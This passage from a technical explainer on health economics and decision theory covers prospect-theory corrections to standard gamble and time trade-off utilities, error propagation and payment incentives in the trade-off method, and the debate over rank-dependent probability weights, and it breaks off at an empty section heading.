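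Typical values may not fit everyone, because people differ. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, use the same formula for the standard gamble but do not use typical values, because studies of prospect theory usually find large differences between individuals. They also warn that assuming a particular formula for the weighting function can leave considerable bias in the corrected results. Participant 3 is an example of the first problem.

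Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker acknowledge that their paper "speculates on the biases and their sizes". In defence, they argue that analysts have kept using the expected-utility formula for want of anything better, despite clear evidence that it gives inconsistent utilities. That formula also assigns everyone the same parameters, which on average fit people worse than the 1992 medians do. Van Osch also defends using standard parameters. Analysts should use estimates for the individual if they have them, but these are hard to obtain in health research, so it seems natural to fall back on the most widely accepted ones.

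The correction can make an answer less accurate if the person is far enough from typical, and how far depends on the answer. Suppose a person states a probability of 0.80, which the correction turns into 0.51. If this person has the typical probability weights, the corrected figure is closer to the truth than 0.80 for any λ above about 1.24, so the correction helps even someone with much less loss aversion than average. But if the person doesn't distort probabilities at all, λ has to be above about 2.1, which is more than the mean of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found. The case for correcting an individual's answer is therefore strong only if that person is likely both to be loss averse and to distort probabilities.

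Differences between individuals matter less when estimating an average over many people. Suppose two respondents both state 0.80 and have typical weights, but one has a λ of 1 and the other a λ of 3.5. Their true utilities are 0.70 and 0.40, which average 0.55. The correction uses a λ of 2.25 for both and gives 0.51. This is too low by 0.19 for the first respondent and too high by 0.11 for the second, but only 0.04 below their average. The uncorrected 0.80 is 0.25 above it. Health services need such averages to compare treatments, but a doctor advising one of these respondents needs that person's own utility.

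This defence works only if the typical values are right for the group and subject being studied, and the 1992 medians describe choices about money. In 2001 researchers had no full set of estimates for health. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) was the first study to measure the utility of life years, probability weighting and loss aversion together. It found loss aversion for health too, and attributed people's caution about gains in life years to pessimistic probability weights rather than to the utility curve, which was almost straight. For losses, though, it found less weighting of a probability of one half. The standard gamble formula always uses the weight for losses, so a weight estimated from choices about money could bias a whole sample's corrected utilities in the same direction. Averaging over more respondents would not remove that error.

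## Do the corrections hold up in later tests?

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used parameters from choices about money to correct the answers of 48 people. Later researchers tried the same parameters on new answers about health. Others measured each respondent's own probability weights and loss aversion, and used those to correct the answers.

### Typical values against the time trade-off

In an early test, reported in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis by the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Two could not answer some of the questions, which left 43.

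The uncorrected standard gamble gave higher utilities than the time trade-off, as it usually does. The effect of the correction depended on the assumed reference point. With full health as the reference point, so that people see only losses, the correction hardly changed the utilities. With death as the reference point, so that they see only gains, the corrected utilities fell and no longer differed significantly from those of the time trade-off. With the sure health state as the reference point, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker assumed, the corrected utilities fell well below those of the time trade-off.

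Death is therefore the better reference point if a correction is judged by how well it makes the methods agree. Van Osch and colleagues still favor the sure health state and conclude that the time trade-off utilities are too high as well. The only known downward bias in the time trade-off comes from the curved utility of life years. They measured that curve with even-chance gambles on length of life, and correcting for it made no significant difference. If no downward bias offsets them, loss aversion and scale compatibility should make the time trade-off utilities too high.

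Probability weighting strengthens this argument a little. Van Osch and colleagues assumed expected utility when they calculated the utility of life years, and the median exponent was 0.80. If people give an even chance a weight of 0.42, an answer to a gamble with even chances of a full life or death that implies an exponent of 0.80 under expected utility implies 1.00 instead, which makes utility linear in life years. But the argument also depends on loss aversion in the time trade-off, which the study didn't measure, and Van Osch and colleagues mention earlier work that found no loss aversion for such long durations.

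Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) reached the opposite conclusion about the time trade-off in a much larger comparison, *Health Utility Bias*. They pooled 27 studies in which people had valued hypothetical health states on a rating scale and by at least one other method. On a rating scale, people give each state a number, but that number depends on which other states are on the list, so a single study's ratings are unreliable. Doctor and colleagues reason that these context effects differ from study to study and should largely cancel over many studies, whereas the standard gamble and the time trade-off are each biased in a consistent direction. The average rating can then serve as a benchmark for both methods.

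| Rating scale minus | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, uncorrected | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Standard gamble, uncorrected | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| Standard gamble, corrected for weighting only | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
| Standard gamble, full 2001 correction | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

These effect sizes give the average difference between two methods as a fraction of how much that difference varies between people, so they are not differences in utility. The correction for probability weighting removes more than half of the gap between the standard gamble and the rating scale. The full correction, which takes the sure health state as the reference point, removes the rest. The uncorrected time trade-off also matches the rating scale, so Doctor and colleagues conclude that its biases largely cancel, as Bleichrodt suggested in 2002.

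The match is exact partly because Doctor and colleagues corrected the average answer from each study, since they didn't have the individual answers. Suppose half of a group state a probability of 0.60 and the other half would accept no risk, which counts as 1.00. Their average is 0.80, which the formula turns into 0.51. Correcting each answer separately gives utilities of 0.35 and 1.00, which average 0.68. The error from correcting averages depends on how widely individual answers vary. Doctor and colleagues expect it to be small because most of the studies had small standard errors, but a standard error also shrinks as a study recruits more people. For most health states, correcting individual answers would have lowered the standard gamble utilities less and left them somewhat above the rating scale values.

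The rating scales used as the benchmark could also be wrong. Nobody has identified a bias that affects them in the same direction everywhere, but Doctor and colleagues accept that one may exist.

### Five questions about the same health state

In their 2005 paper, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods instead of two. Sixty-five economics students in Murcia came to five sessions, at least a week apart, and answered one type of question in each. They valued two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. State A involved moderate pain and anxiety and some trouble with walking and washing. In state B, the person was also unable to work or study.

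Three of the methods compare a sure outcome with a lottery, and the other two compare two lotteries. The table shows the median answers about 24 years in state A, with the utilities that follow from them under expected utility, under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and under prospect theory with the median parameters that Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to the students' answers:

| Question | Median answer | Expected utility | 1992 parameters | Fitted parameters |
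|---|---|---|---|---|
| What chance of 24 healthy years, with death otherwise, is as good as 24 years in A? | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| How many years in A are as good as that lottery? | 27 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| How many healthy years must the lottery offer to be as good as 24 years in A? | 28 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35 percent chance of 24 years in A? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
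| What number of healthy years, also with a 35 percent chance, is as good as that? | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The second and third questions used the probability the student gave in answer to the first, so a consistent expected-utility maximiser would have answered 24 to both.

Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods in pairs and counted how many of the ten pairs differed significantly for each of six combinations of state and duration. Under expected utility, with every year of life counting equally, 44 of the 60 comparisons differed (6 to 9 per combination). With the 1992 parameters, 33 differed (4 to 7 per combination), and with fitted parameters, 15 differed (1 to 4 per combination).

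The result for fitted parameters overstates how well the correction works, because Bleichrodt and colleagues chose the loss aversion coefficient, the two weighting parameters and the curvature of utility for years to bring the five utilities as close together as possible. With four adjustable numbers and only five utilities, the differences were bound to shrink. Flexibility doesn't explain all of the reduction, since expected utility with an adjustable curve for years still left 45 differences. But a rival theory with only two adjustable numbers, in which people use a more sharply curved utility function whenever one of the options is certain, left 27. The 1992 parameters test the correction more fairly because nobody fitted them to these answers, and they gave a modest improvement.

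The improvement came from the questions with a sure outcome. In the table, the 1992 parameters lower the first three utilities from 0.60–0.79 to 0.41–0.47. But the correction did not reproduce every detail of the 2001 result. This time it tended to leave the probability-equivalence utilities below the certainty-equivalence utilities, and some of these differences were significant for state A.

### Why comparisons of two lotteries gained nothing

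The last question in the table compares two lotteries, each with a 35 percent chance of a good outcome and death otherwise. If people take death as their reference point, the good outcome has a weight of w⁺(0.35) in both lotteries, so the weight cancels. The utility is then 11/24, or 0.46, whatever the weight is, and needs no correction.

In the question before it, the two probabilities differ, and the corrected utility is

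u = w⁺(0.17) / w⁺(0.35).

The 1992 parameters give a 17 percent chance a weight of 0.24 and leave a 35 percent chance almost unchanged at 0.34. This raises the utility from 0.49 to 0.70. The two lottery comparisons agreed under expected utility but disagree after the correction.

Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that their students overweighted chances of 10 to 20 percent much less than Tversky and Kahneman's students did. They also note that the result fits other evidence that expected utility fails mainly when one option is certain. If this holds generally, analysts could ask people to compare two lotteries and use expected utility without the correction. McCord and de Neufville's small experiment with money also gave some support to this approach. But it works only for people who weight small probabilities much as these students did, so it would fail for Ben, who has the typical weights.

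The published medians also show how well a correction predicts answers that it did not use. If we know only the probability from the first question and assume that every year of life counts equally, we can predict how many healthy years the students named in the last one:

| State and duration | A, 13 | A, 24 | A, 38 | B, 13 | B, 24 | B, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by expected utility | 7.5 | 16.3 | 27.4 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 22.4 |
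| Predicted with 1992 parameters | 4.4 | 9.7 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Median answer | 6 | 11 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The corrected predictions are much closer in five of the six cases. Expected utility could match their accuracy if later years counted for much less than earlier ones. For 24 years in state A, an exponent of 0.45 would lower its prediction to 10.2 years.

For the question about an unknown chance of healthy years, the correction predicts answers between 3 and 7 percent, but the median answers were between 13 and 17 percent. Expected utility predicts 17 to 25 percent, which is too high but closer. The 1992 parameters therefore predict one type of lottery comparison well, but they predict the other less accurately than expected utility does.

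### Measuring a person's own weights

If typical parameters fit some people and some questions poorly, the obvious remedy is to measure each person's own parameters. With Ben's utility scale from the trade-off method, one certainty equivalent was enough to estimate the weight he gives to an even chance. We can estimate his weight for any other probability by asking the same question with that probability.

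If the standard sequence runs from x₀ to xₙ, with utilities from 0 to 1, and z is the sure amount that is as good as (xₙ, p; x₀), then

w⁺(p) = U(z).

If z falls between two members of the sequence, xⱼ and xⱼ₊₁, the analyst can interpolate:

w⁺(p) ≈ [j + (z − xⱼ)/(xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ)] / n.

Each further probability takes one more question, and a sequence of losses gives the weights for losses in the same way.

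The analyst could avoid interpolation by fixing the sure amount at xⱼ and asking for the probability, whose weight would then be exactly j/n. But fixing that amount encourages people to treat it as their reference point, and loss aversion would then distort the estimated weight.

Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, extended this kind of work from money to medical decisions. They first measured utility by the trade-off method, then measured the probability weights without assuming a formula for the weighting function, so their results could reveal unusual patterns in a person's weights.

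A shorter procedure skips the standard sequence but assumes that utility follows a power function. In their 2008 study, Abdellaoui and colleagues kept the probability fixed and asked for the certainty equivalents G of several lotteries with outcomes x and y. If δ⁺ is the weight of the fixed probability and α is the exponent of utility for gains, then

G = [δ⁺·(x^α − y^α) + y^α]^(1/α).

A few answers are enough to estimate both unknowns, because the same δ⁺ appears in every equation. Questions about losses give an exponent β and a weight δ⁻ in the same way. The procedure takes 10 to 12 questions, including those for loss aversion, and lasts about 15 minutes.

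### Measuring loss aversion

Measuring loss aversion requires at least one question that mixes a gain with a loss. Abdellaoui and colleagues chose a gain G* and asked which loss, of size L*, would make an even chance of the two as good as no change. The weighted gain must then equal the weighted loss:

δ⁺·(G*)^α = λ·δ⁻·(L*)^β.

Everything except λ is known from the earlier questions. The median λ was 2.61, and the middle half of the students had values from 1.51 to 5.51. Another five of the 47 would not accept any loss in return for a possible gain, so the method gave no λ for them.

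The estimate of 2.61 for λ depends on the unit in which the analyst counts money, because the power functions for gains and losses had different exponents. In one question, the students typically matched a gain of €4,215 with a loss of €2,040. With the median exponents of 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses and the median weights, λ is about 2.6 if money is in units of €10,000, but about 0.4 if it is in single euros. The predicted choices are the same either way, but an analyst can't take the coefficient from such a study and put it into a correction formula without checking the unit.

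*Prospect theory in the health domain* adapted the procedure to length of life, using exponential utility curves instead of power functions. The researchers told 80 students to imagine they had 30 more years to live, so that a longer life counted as a gain and a shorter one as a loss. They reported less loss aversion than studies of money usually find. If that holds more widely, a coefficient of 2.25 corrects health answers too strongly.

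Abdellaoui and colleagues, in their 2013 paper on the source-dependence of utility, avoid both the power function and the problem with units. Let U now include loss aversion, with U(0) = 0 at the reference point. The analyst chooses a gain G and asks three questions:

(G, p; L) ~ 0, where the person names the loss L

x₁⁺ ~ (G, p; 0), where the person names the gain x₁⁺

x₁⁻ ~ (0, p; L), where the person names the loss x₁⁻

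The answers imply

w⁺(p)·U(G) + w⁻(1 − p)·U(L) = 0,

U(x₁⁺) = w⁺(p)·U(G),

U(x₁⁻) = w⁻(1 − p)·U(L).

Putting the last two into the first gives U(x₁⁺) = −U(x₁⁻). The gain x₁⁺ is exactly as far above the reference point in utility as the loss x₁⁻ is below it, and neither weight has to be known. If utility is nearly straight over these first steps, the loss aversion coefficient is the ratio of their sizes:

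λ ≈ x₁⁺ / (−x₁⁻).

Suppose someone finds an even chance of gaining 5 years of life or losing 3 as good as no change. They also find an even chance of gaining 5 years or nothing as good as gaining 2 for sure, and an even chance of losing 3 years or nothing as bad as losing 1 for sure. Then λ is 2/1, or 2.

The analyst can continue the scale in both directions with trade-off questions. For gains, the gauge outcomes are a small loss k, which the analyst chooses, and a larger loss K, which the person names so that

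(x₁⁺, p; K) ~ (0, p; k).

The next gain then satisfies (x₂⁺, p; K) ~ (x₁⁺, p; k), and so on. The same procedure gives the losses, with gains as gauge outcomes. Because the first step up equals the first step down, the outcomes form a single standard sequence from losses through the reference point to gains.

In an experiment with 75 students and imaginary sums of up to several thousand euros, the median λ was 1.86 when the probabilities were known. Of the 72 students with usable answers, 56 were loss averse, 13 gave gains more weight than losses, and 3 weighted them equally. But the method uses very few answers. If the person in the example had named 1.5 years instead of 1 for the sure loss, λ would have been 1.33 instead of 2.

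### Correcting each person's answers

In 2019, Lipman and colleagues combined these procedures in a study of 99 business students in Rotterdam. They measured each student's utility of gained and lost life years, probability weights and loss aversion, and used the results to correct that student's standard gamble and time trade-off answers. Two students refused to give up any years, which left 97.

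The standard gamble formula was the one from 2001 with the student's own numbers in it. The time trade-off needed a new formula. Suppose that 16 healthy years are as good as 25 years with a condition, and that the 25 years are the reference point. Let u be the utility of the condition and v the utility of 16 years as a share of the utility of 25 years. Better health during the 16 years is a gain of v·(1 − u). The years given up would have been years with the condition, so losing them costs (1 − v)·u, which counts λ times. The person is indifferent if

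v·(1 − u) = λ·(1 − v)·u,

so the corrected utility is

u = v / [v + λ·(1 − v)].

If every year counts equally, v is 0.64. With a λ of 2, the utility of the condition falls from 0.64 to 0.47.

The students valued three fairly mild health states, each lasting from age 50 to death at 70. Before correction, the standard gamble gave utilities 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the time trade-off, and all three differences were significant. After correction, the differences were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and none was significant.

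This worked only when the analysis let each student's weights follow any pattern. When Lipman and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and a power function to the same students' answers, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained, mostly because the standard gamble's utilities stayed too high. An analyst who measures individual parameters but fits them to a standard formula may therefore lose much of the benefit.

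The part of the correction that allows for the curved utility of years lowered the time trade-off utilities, although it was expected to raise them. The students saw the years they gave up as losses, and the first years lost mattered more to them than later ones, which is the opposite of the traditional assumption.

### Agreement at the wrong level

The corrected utilities were very low. The mildest state involved only slight problems with walking and daily activities. The official Dutch values, which come from a survey of the general public, give it 0.876. The students' uncorrected time trade-off gave 0.665, and the correction lowered this to 0.492, making a year in this state worth less than half a healthy year. Lipman and colleagues note that young, healthy students may differ from the public and that the framing of the questions may have lowered the values. They call for more research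 before anyone uses the corrected numbers.

The agreement between the methods does little to answer this worry, because it hardly depends on the correction for loss aversion. The corrected utilities from the two methods are

w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)] and v / [v + λ·(1 − v)].

The two utilities are equal if and only if w⁺(p)·(1 − v) = w⁻(1 − p)·v, and λ does not appear in that condition. If a person's two answers agree when λ is 2, they also agree when λ is 1 or 5. A larger λ lowers both utilities together.

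The averages for the mildest state show the same thing:

| Correction | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.537 | 0.630 | 0.093 |
| Curvature and weighting only | 0.611 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| All | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.014 |

Correcting for loss aversion alone lowers both utilities by about 0.12 and slightly widens the gap between them. Correcting for everything else removes most of the gap but leaves both utilities above 0.6. Agreement between the two methods is therefore little help in deciding whether this health state is worth 0.6 or 0.5.

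Other comparisons provide more evidence about loss aversion. Certainty equivalents don't involve λ if people take one of the lottery's outcomes as their reference point, so the agreement between certainty and probability equivalence in 2001 did depend on a λ of about 2. The rating scale doesn't involve λ either, so Doctor and colleagues' result is also relevant. But the first comparison relies on that assumption about the reference point, and the second assumes that ratings have no systematic bias.

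A more direct check is to show people their utilities and ask whether the numbers are right. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) did this with 150 members of the Dutch public in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*. In interviews, respondents valued six health states lasting ten years, from slight problems to the worst state in the descriptive system. The interviewer explained how health services use such values, showed respondents the utility each answer implied and let them change it. Separate questions measured their loss aversion and how they valued later years compared with earlier ones.

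Some people consider the worst states worse than death, and the ordinary time trade-off can't measure this. For these states, respondents choose between T healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. Someone who considers the two options equally good when T is 6 gives the state a utility of (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

The correction here depends on the reference point. If people start from the fixed option, with its ten healthy years and ten bad ones, λ cancels and only the curvature of utility matters. If they start from ten healthy years, the negative utility has to be multiplied by λ. The researchers calculated both, because nobody knows which reference point people use:

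| Mean utility, mildest to worst state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the answers | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.23 | −0.21 | −0.68 |
| After respondents' own changes | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.15 | −0.72 |
| Corrected, starting from the fixed option | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.47 | −0.94 |
| Corrected, starting from ten healthy years | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.32 | −1.88 | −3.41 |

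The choice of reference point moves the average for the worst state from −0.94 to −3.41. A few people with very high loss aversion strongly influence such averages. The median loss-aversion coefficient λ was 2, but the mean was 3.5.

Depending on the state, between 38 and 69 percent of respondents left their utility as it was. Those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it, and for four of the six states a significant majority of the changes went in the direction the correction predicted. But the changes were small. For the second-mildest state, respondents' changes lowered the average utility from 0.80 to 0.76, while the corrections lowered it to 0.70 or 0.67.

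Lipman and colleagues say that the correction may go too far, but they don't assume the respondents' own figures are correct either. Respondents may have changed their figures too little, because people tend to stay close to a number they are shown. The slider also stopped at −1, which ruled out some of the corrected values for the worst states. A person who moves a slider gives up no years of life, so the adjusted figure may reflect a different way of thinking rather than a better measurement of the same utility. The respondents' changes are therefore better evidence for the direction of the correction than for its size.

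## What can go wrong with the trade-off method?

Analysts can use the trade-off method without knowing how a person weights probabilities and losses, but each answer becomes part of the next question. A mistake in one answer can therefore affect later ones, and participants who earn money from their answers may have a reason to exaggerate them. The method also assumes that an event carries the same weight in every question. Several recent experiments cast doubt on prospect theory's account of those weights.

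### How errors build up

A single mistake does little harm. Suppose Ana says $150 instead of $144 on the first question. If she makes no more mistakes, her next answers are $203 and $264 instead of $196 and $256. These amounts are too high, but each step after the first still adds the right amount of utility. The analyst gives $150 a utility of 1/3 and $203 a utility of 2/3, while the true values on this scale are 0.36 and 0.68.

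If every answer contains an error, the errors add up. Wakker and Deneffe note that if the errors are independent and of equal size on average, the error in the ninth amount should be about three times the error in the first, because the sum of nine such errors has nine times the variance of one, and so three times the standard deviation.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, worked out what this does to the utilities. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in each answer, measured in utility, w the weight of the event that brings the measured outcome, and n the number of steps. The analyst sets the utility of the starting amount to 0 and that of the last amount to 1, so these two contain no error by definition. The utility of the i-th amount is correct on average, and its variance is

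i·(1 − i/n)·σ²/w².

The variance is largest in the middle of the sequence. With nine steps, the standard deviation is 0.94σ/w for the first answer and 1.49σ/w for the fourth and fifth, and it falls to zero at the ninth. This is consistent with Wakker and Deneffe's factor of three, which concerns the size of the ninth amount, because Blavatskyy's formula concerns the shape of the curve between the two ends.

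According to the formula, a finer sequence is less accurate in the middle. If an analyst covers the same range in 16 steps instead of 4, the standard deviation at the midpoint doubles. Using an event with a larger weight reduces the errors. Ben gives a 75 percent chance a weight of 0.57 and an even chance a weight of 0.42, so using the 75 percent chance would shrink his errors by about a quarter if he answered both kinds of question equally carefully.

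Each question in the trade-off method starts from the previous answer, so an error in one answer carries forward to the next. If each answer overshoots by the same amount of utility, the ninth is off by nine times as much as the first, but the amounts are still equally spaced in utility and the measured curve keeps its shape. Errors that grow or shrink along the sequence distort the curve.

Blavatskyy proposes shortening the chain by using certainty equivalents to halve the range repeatedly. Dividing a range into 16 equal parts then takes four rounds of halving, compared with 16 links in the trade-off method. Halving requires a probability whose weight is exactly one half, which the analyst can find from a two-step standard sequence x₀, x₁, x₂. The person says what chance of x₂, with x₀ otherwise, is as good as x₁ for sure. For Ben, the right answer would be about 0.65. The analyst then uses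 that probability in all the certainty equivalence questions.

This procedure is more efficient once the analyst wants enough points on the curve, provided that trade-off questions produce errors at least as large as those from the other questions. Blavatskyy puts a cautious threshold at 19 outcomes when the errors are equal and the event has a weight of one half or less. Experiments at the time used trade-off sequences of only four to six steps, so switching would have done little to make them more efficient.

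The procedure also reintroduces a sure outcome. If Ben treats x₁ as his reference point and has a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, he asks for a 79 percent chance instead of 65. He gives that chance a weight of 0.60, so each amount the analyst places halfway up an interval is actually 60 percent of the way up. Averaging many people's answers would cancel out random errors but not this bias.

Blavatskyy found no experiment that had measured the size of the errors, but the answers about life years from 1996 give some indication. The standard deviation across participants grew by a factor of 4.7, from 2.5 years for the first answer to 11.7 for the fourth. Independent errors alone would have doubled it. It would have quadrupled if each person had taken steps of constant length, with the length differing between people. The observed growth suggests that lasting differences between people mattered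 more than random slips. Such differences are harmless if they come from different probability weights.

This is somewhat reassuring about group averages, but each person gave only one answer per step, so an individual's curve can still be far off. The errors also carry over into any probability weights the analyst derives from the curve. If the middle of someone's utility curve comes out too high, so do the weights. A study could therefore find that people with more curved utility also weight probabilities differently, only because the same error affected both measurements.

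### Paying people for their answers

Experimenters often pay participants according to their answers, partly because, as Blavatskyy notes, real payments seem to make choices less random. They commonly draw an amount at random after each answer. Suppose Ana says that a coin toss paying $9 on tails would have to pay $144 on heads to be as good as one that pays $100 on heads and $25 on tails. If the random amount is at least $144, she plays the toss that pays this amount on heads and $9 on tails. Otherwise she plays the toss with $100 and $25. If this is the only question, she does best to answer truthfully, because she then always gets the toss she prefers.

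In the trade-off method, however, her answer reappears in the next question. If she says $200 instead of $144, the second question starts from a toss that pays $200 on heads and $25 on tails. Exaggerating can hurt her in the first question. If the random amount is $180, for instance, she has to play the toss with $100 and $25 although she prefers the one with $180 and $9. But if the random amounts are spread evenly between $100 and $400, the exaggeration lowers the expected utility of the first question by only 0.10 and raises that of the second by 0.46. If the experimenter pays out one of the two questions at random, Ana's overall expected utility is therefore higher when she exaggerates.

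Suppose a respondent inflates her first answer and then answers honestly. Her sequence is $100, $200, $261, $329, and the analyst gives $200 a utility of 1/3, when the true value is about one half. She has a reason to inflate every answer except the last, because each earlier answer is used in the next question.

The simplest solution is to ask about imaginary outcomes, as most trade-off studies have done, partly because large sums are too expensive to pay out. Experimenters who do pay can try to hide the link, for example by mixing in unrelated questions, but this fails with any participant who notices their earlier answers reappearing. Participants in the 1996 experiments would easily have noticed, because they kept their earlier answers in view on a separate sheet, but they were not paid according to their answers.

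The Prince system, introduced in *Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021), removes the incentive to exaggerate instead of hiding it. Before the first question, each participant draws a sealed envelope that contains one real choice. At the end, the experimenter opens the envelope and uses the participant's answers as instructions for which option to pick. Later questions can still depend on earlier answers, but no answer can change what is in the envelope, so exaggerating can only make the experimenter pick the wrong option. Johnson and colleagues got better results with Prince than with a standard version of paying for one randomly chosen question. They also found that utility was closer to a straight line than researchers had usually thought.

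### Rules of thumb

People may answer trade-off questions with a rule of thumb. In Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments, 16 of the 81 people gave equally spaced answers, which could reflect either a straight utility curve or a simple rule. Wakker and Deneffe had expected trade-off questions to discourage such rules, because each question asks how large a gain would make up for a given loss. Certainty equivalence was no better in this respect, since 20 of the 81 answered with the lottery's average payoff, including 12 of the 16 who gave equally spaced answers.

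A probability other than one half can help to tell a straight utility curve from a simple rule. If the measured outcome has a one-third chance, someone with a straight utility curve who weights probabilities correctly should add twice the difference between the gauge outcomes at each step. Someone who just matches the loss on one side with an equal gain on the other would add only that difference. The 2007 experiment near Paris used a one-third chance and gauge outcomes that differed by 1,000 francs. The average first step was 3,048 francs and the steps then grew to more than 4,600, so the typical student was neither matching the loss nor adding a constant amount.

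The rule a person uses to choose answers determines the utility curve the analyst finds. Adding a constant amount to the previous answer gives a straight line, and adding a constant percentage gives a logarithmic curve. If a fifth of a sample adds a constant amount, the sample's average curve will look straighter than the one implied by the preferences of the other four fifths.

### Uneven ranges

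The analyst can fix where a sequence starts or where it ends, but not both. In the 1996 money experiment, everyone started at 100,000, and after four steps the researchers in Mannheim had reached 709,000 marks on average and the students in Maastricht 1,133,000 guilders. Wakker and Deneffe expressed each answer as a fraction of the person's own range, but this doesn't make the answers fully comparable, because a curve looks more bent over a wider range. For someone with Ana's square-root utility, the amount halfway up in utility would be 39 percent of the way up the researchers' range and 36 percent of the way up the students'. That gap is as large as some of the differences between methods that the experiment was meant to detect, although comparisons within one person avoid the problem.

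An open end also affects who stays in the sample. The four people for whom no length of life was long enough in the last question had given the highest answers until then, so excluding them lowered the averages. When Wakker and Deneffe also excluded the four people with the shortest sequences, the average final answer rose from 31.5 to 33.1 years.

### Do weights depend on rank?

Even careful and honest answers would mislead the analyst if people did not weight outcomes as the method assumes. In prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the lottery. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) tested this in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* with three-outcome lotteries. One gave a 40 percent chance of an amount X, a 30 percent chance of $24 and a 30 percent chance of $18. The experimenters raised the $24 by $5 and asked how far the $18 would have to fall to make the new lottery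 only as good as the old one. The reduction shows how much weight the $24 carries compared with the $18.

The amount X is the same in both lotteries, so it matters only by changing where the $24 ranks. The $24 is the middle outcome when X is $30 or more and the best when X is between $19 and $23. Bernheim and Sprenger also estimated a weighting function from the same people's certainty equivalents and found the usual inverse S. That function gives the $24 a weight of 0.33 as the best outcome and 0.21 as the middle one. The reduction in the $18 should therefore drop from about $4.10 to about $2.60 when X moves above $24. The actual averages were $4.32 and $4.34. Across the experiment, the relative weights changed by at most about 3 percent, while the participants' certainty equivalents implied changes of 20 to 40 percent.

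When Bernheim and Sprenger kept the ranking fixed and changed the probabilities, the weights changed in a clearly nonlinear way. This is evidence against a straight weighting function, which would otherwise explain the earlier result, because weights that equal the probabilities don't depend on rank. In the published version, *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), they therefore conclude that people distort probabilities but ignore rank. They also found that people valued a lottery less when one of its outcomes was split into two slightly different ones. They suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes, which they call complexity aversion.

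In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) argues that their experiment did not measure preferences. Participants made hundreds of choices between lotteries that differed by only a few dollars, so they had little reason to think and probably fell back on simple rules. One such rule is to ignore any outcome that both lotteries share. Someone who follows this rule will show no rank dependence, whatever their preferences are.

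Bernheim and Sprenger had tried to rule this out with a second experiment in which the two lotteries shared no outcome, and again found no effect of rank. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger then ran seven new versions with 697 people, reported in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022). They explained the probabilities more thoroughly, cut the number of decisions and in some versions multiplied the amounts by 4 or 16. In the pooled results, the change of rank altered the reduction by 1 to 3 percent, with a standard error of about 3 percent. They also point out that fatigue or boredom should have hidden the ordinary distortion of probabilities too, which the first experiment had shown clearly.

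Wakker replies that the new versions mostly increased the amounts but not the differences between the lotteries, and those differences give people a reason to choose carefully. Only one version with real payments raised the difference, from $5 to $20. In that version the reduction changed with rank by about 15 percent, or roughly two standard errors, but in the opposite direction to what an inverse S predicts. One such result among seven versions could be chance.

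Earlier experiments are also inconclusive. Wakker cites his 2007 study with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and mostly supported rank dependence, although some weights changed when the ranks had not. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues repeatedly found weights falling where prospect theory predicts they will rise. Wakker's online appendix (2022) lists 59 publications that report violations of prospect theory. He still defends the theory as the best available, arguing that far more results support it and that the alternatives do worse.

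Weights that ignore rank have absurd consequences in lotteries with many outcomes. Wakker's example is a lottery with a 1 percent chance of each of 99 different prizes, all a tiny fraction above $1, and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Since people overweight a 1 percent chance, the 99 weights add up to more than 5. With the 1992 parameters, someone who used these weights would pay $6.90 for a lottery that can't pay much more than $1.

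The two sides disagree less about the data than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, a rejoinder to a further reply from Bernheim and Sprenger, Wakker (2024) accepts that the nonlinear response to probabilities, combined with the missing effect of rank, violates prospect theory. But Wakker denies that the violation is new, and describes it as a roundabout demonstration of a known effect, in which splitting an outcome into parts changes its total weight.

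The trade-off method works whichever side is right. Let s be the weight of the event that brings the measured outcome and t the weight of the other event. If weights ignore rank, s and t need not add up to 1, but Ana's first answer still means that

s·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = t·[U(R) − U(r)],

and her second answer gives the same equation for the step from x₁ to x₂. The steps are equal again. An analyst who keeps the gauge outcomes outside the measured range, as rank dependence requires, has taken an unnecessary precaution but lost nothing. A dislike of extra outcomes cancels too, because both lotteries in a trade-off question have two. The analyst only has to avoid pairing equal amounts, such as $25 on heads with $25 on tails, which would turn the coin toss into a sure $25.

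### Losses, certainty and complexity

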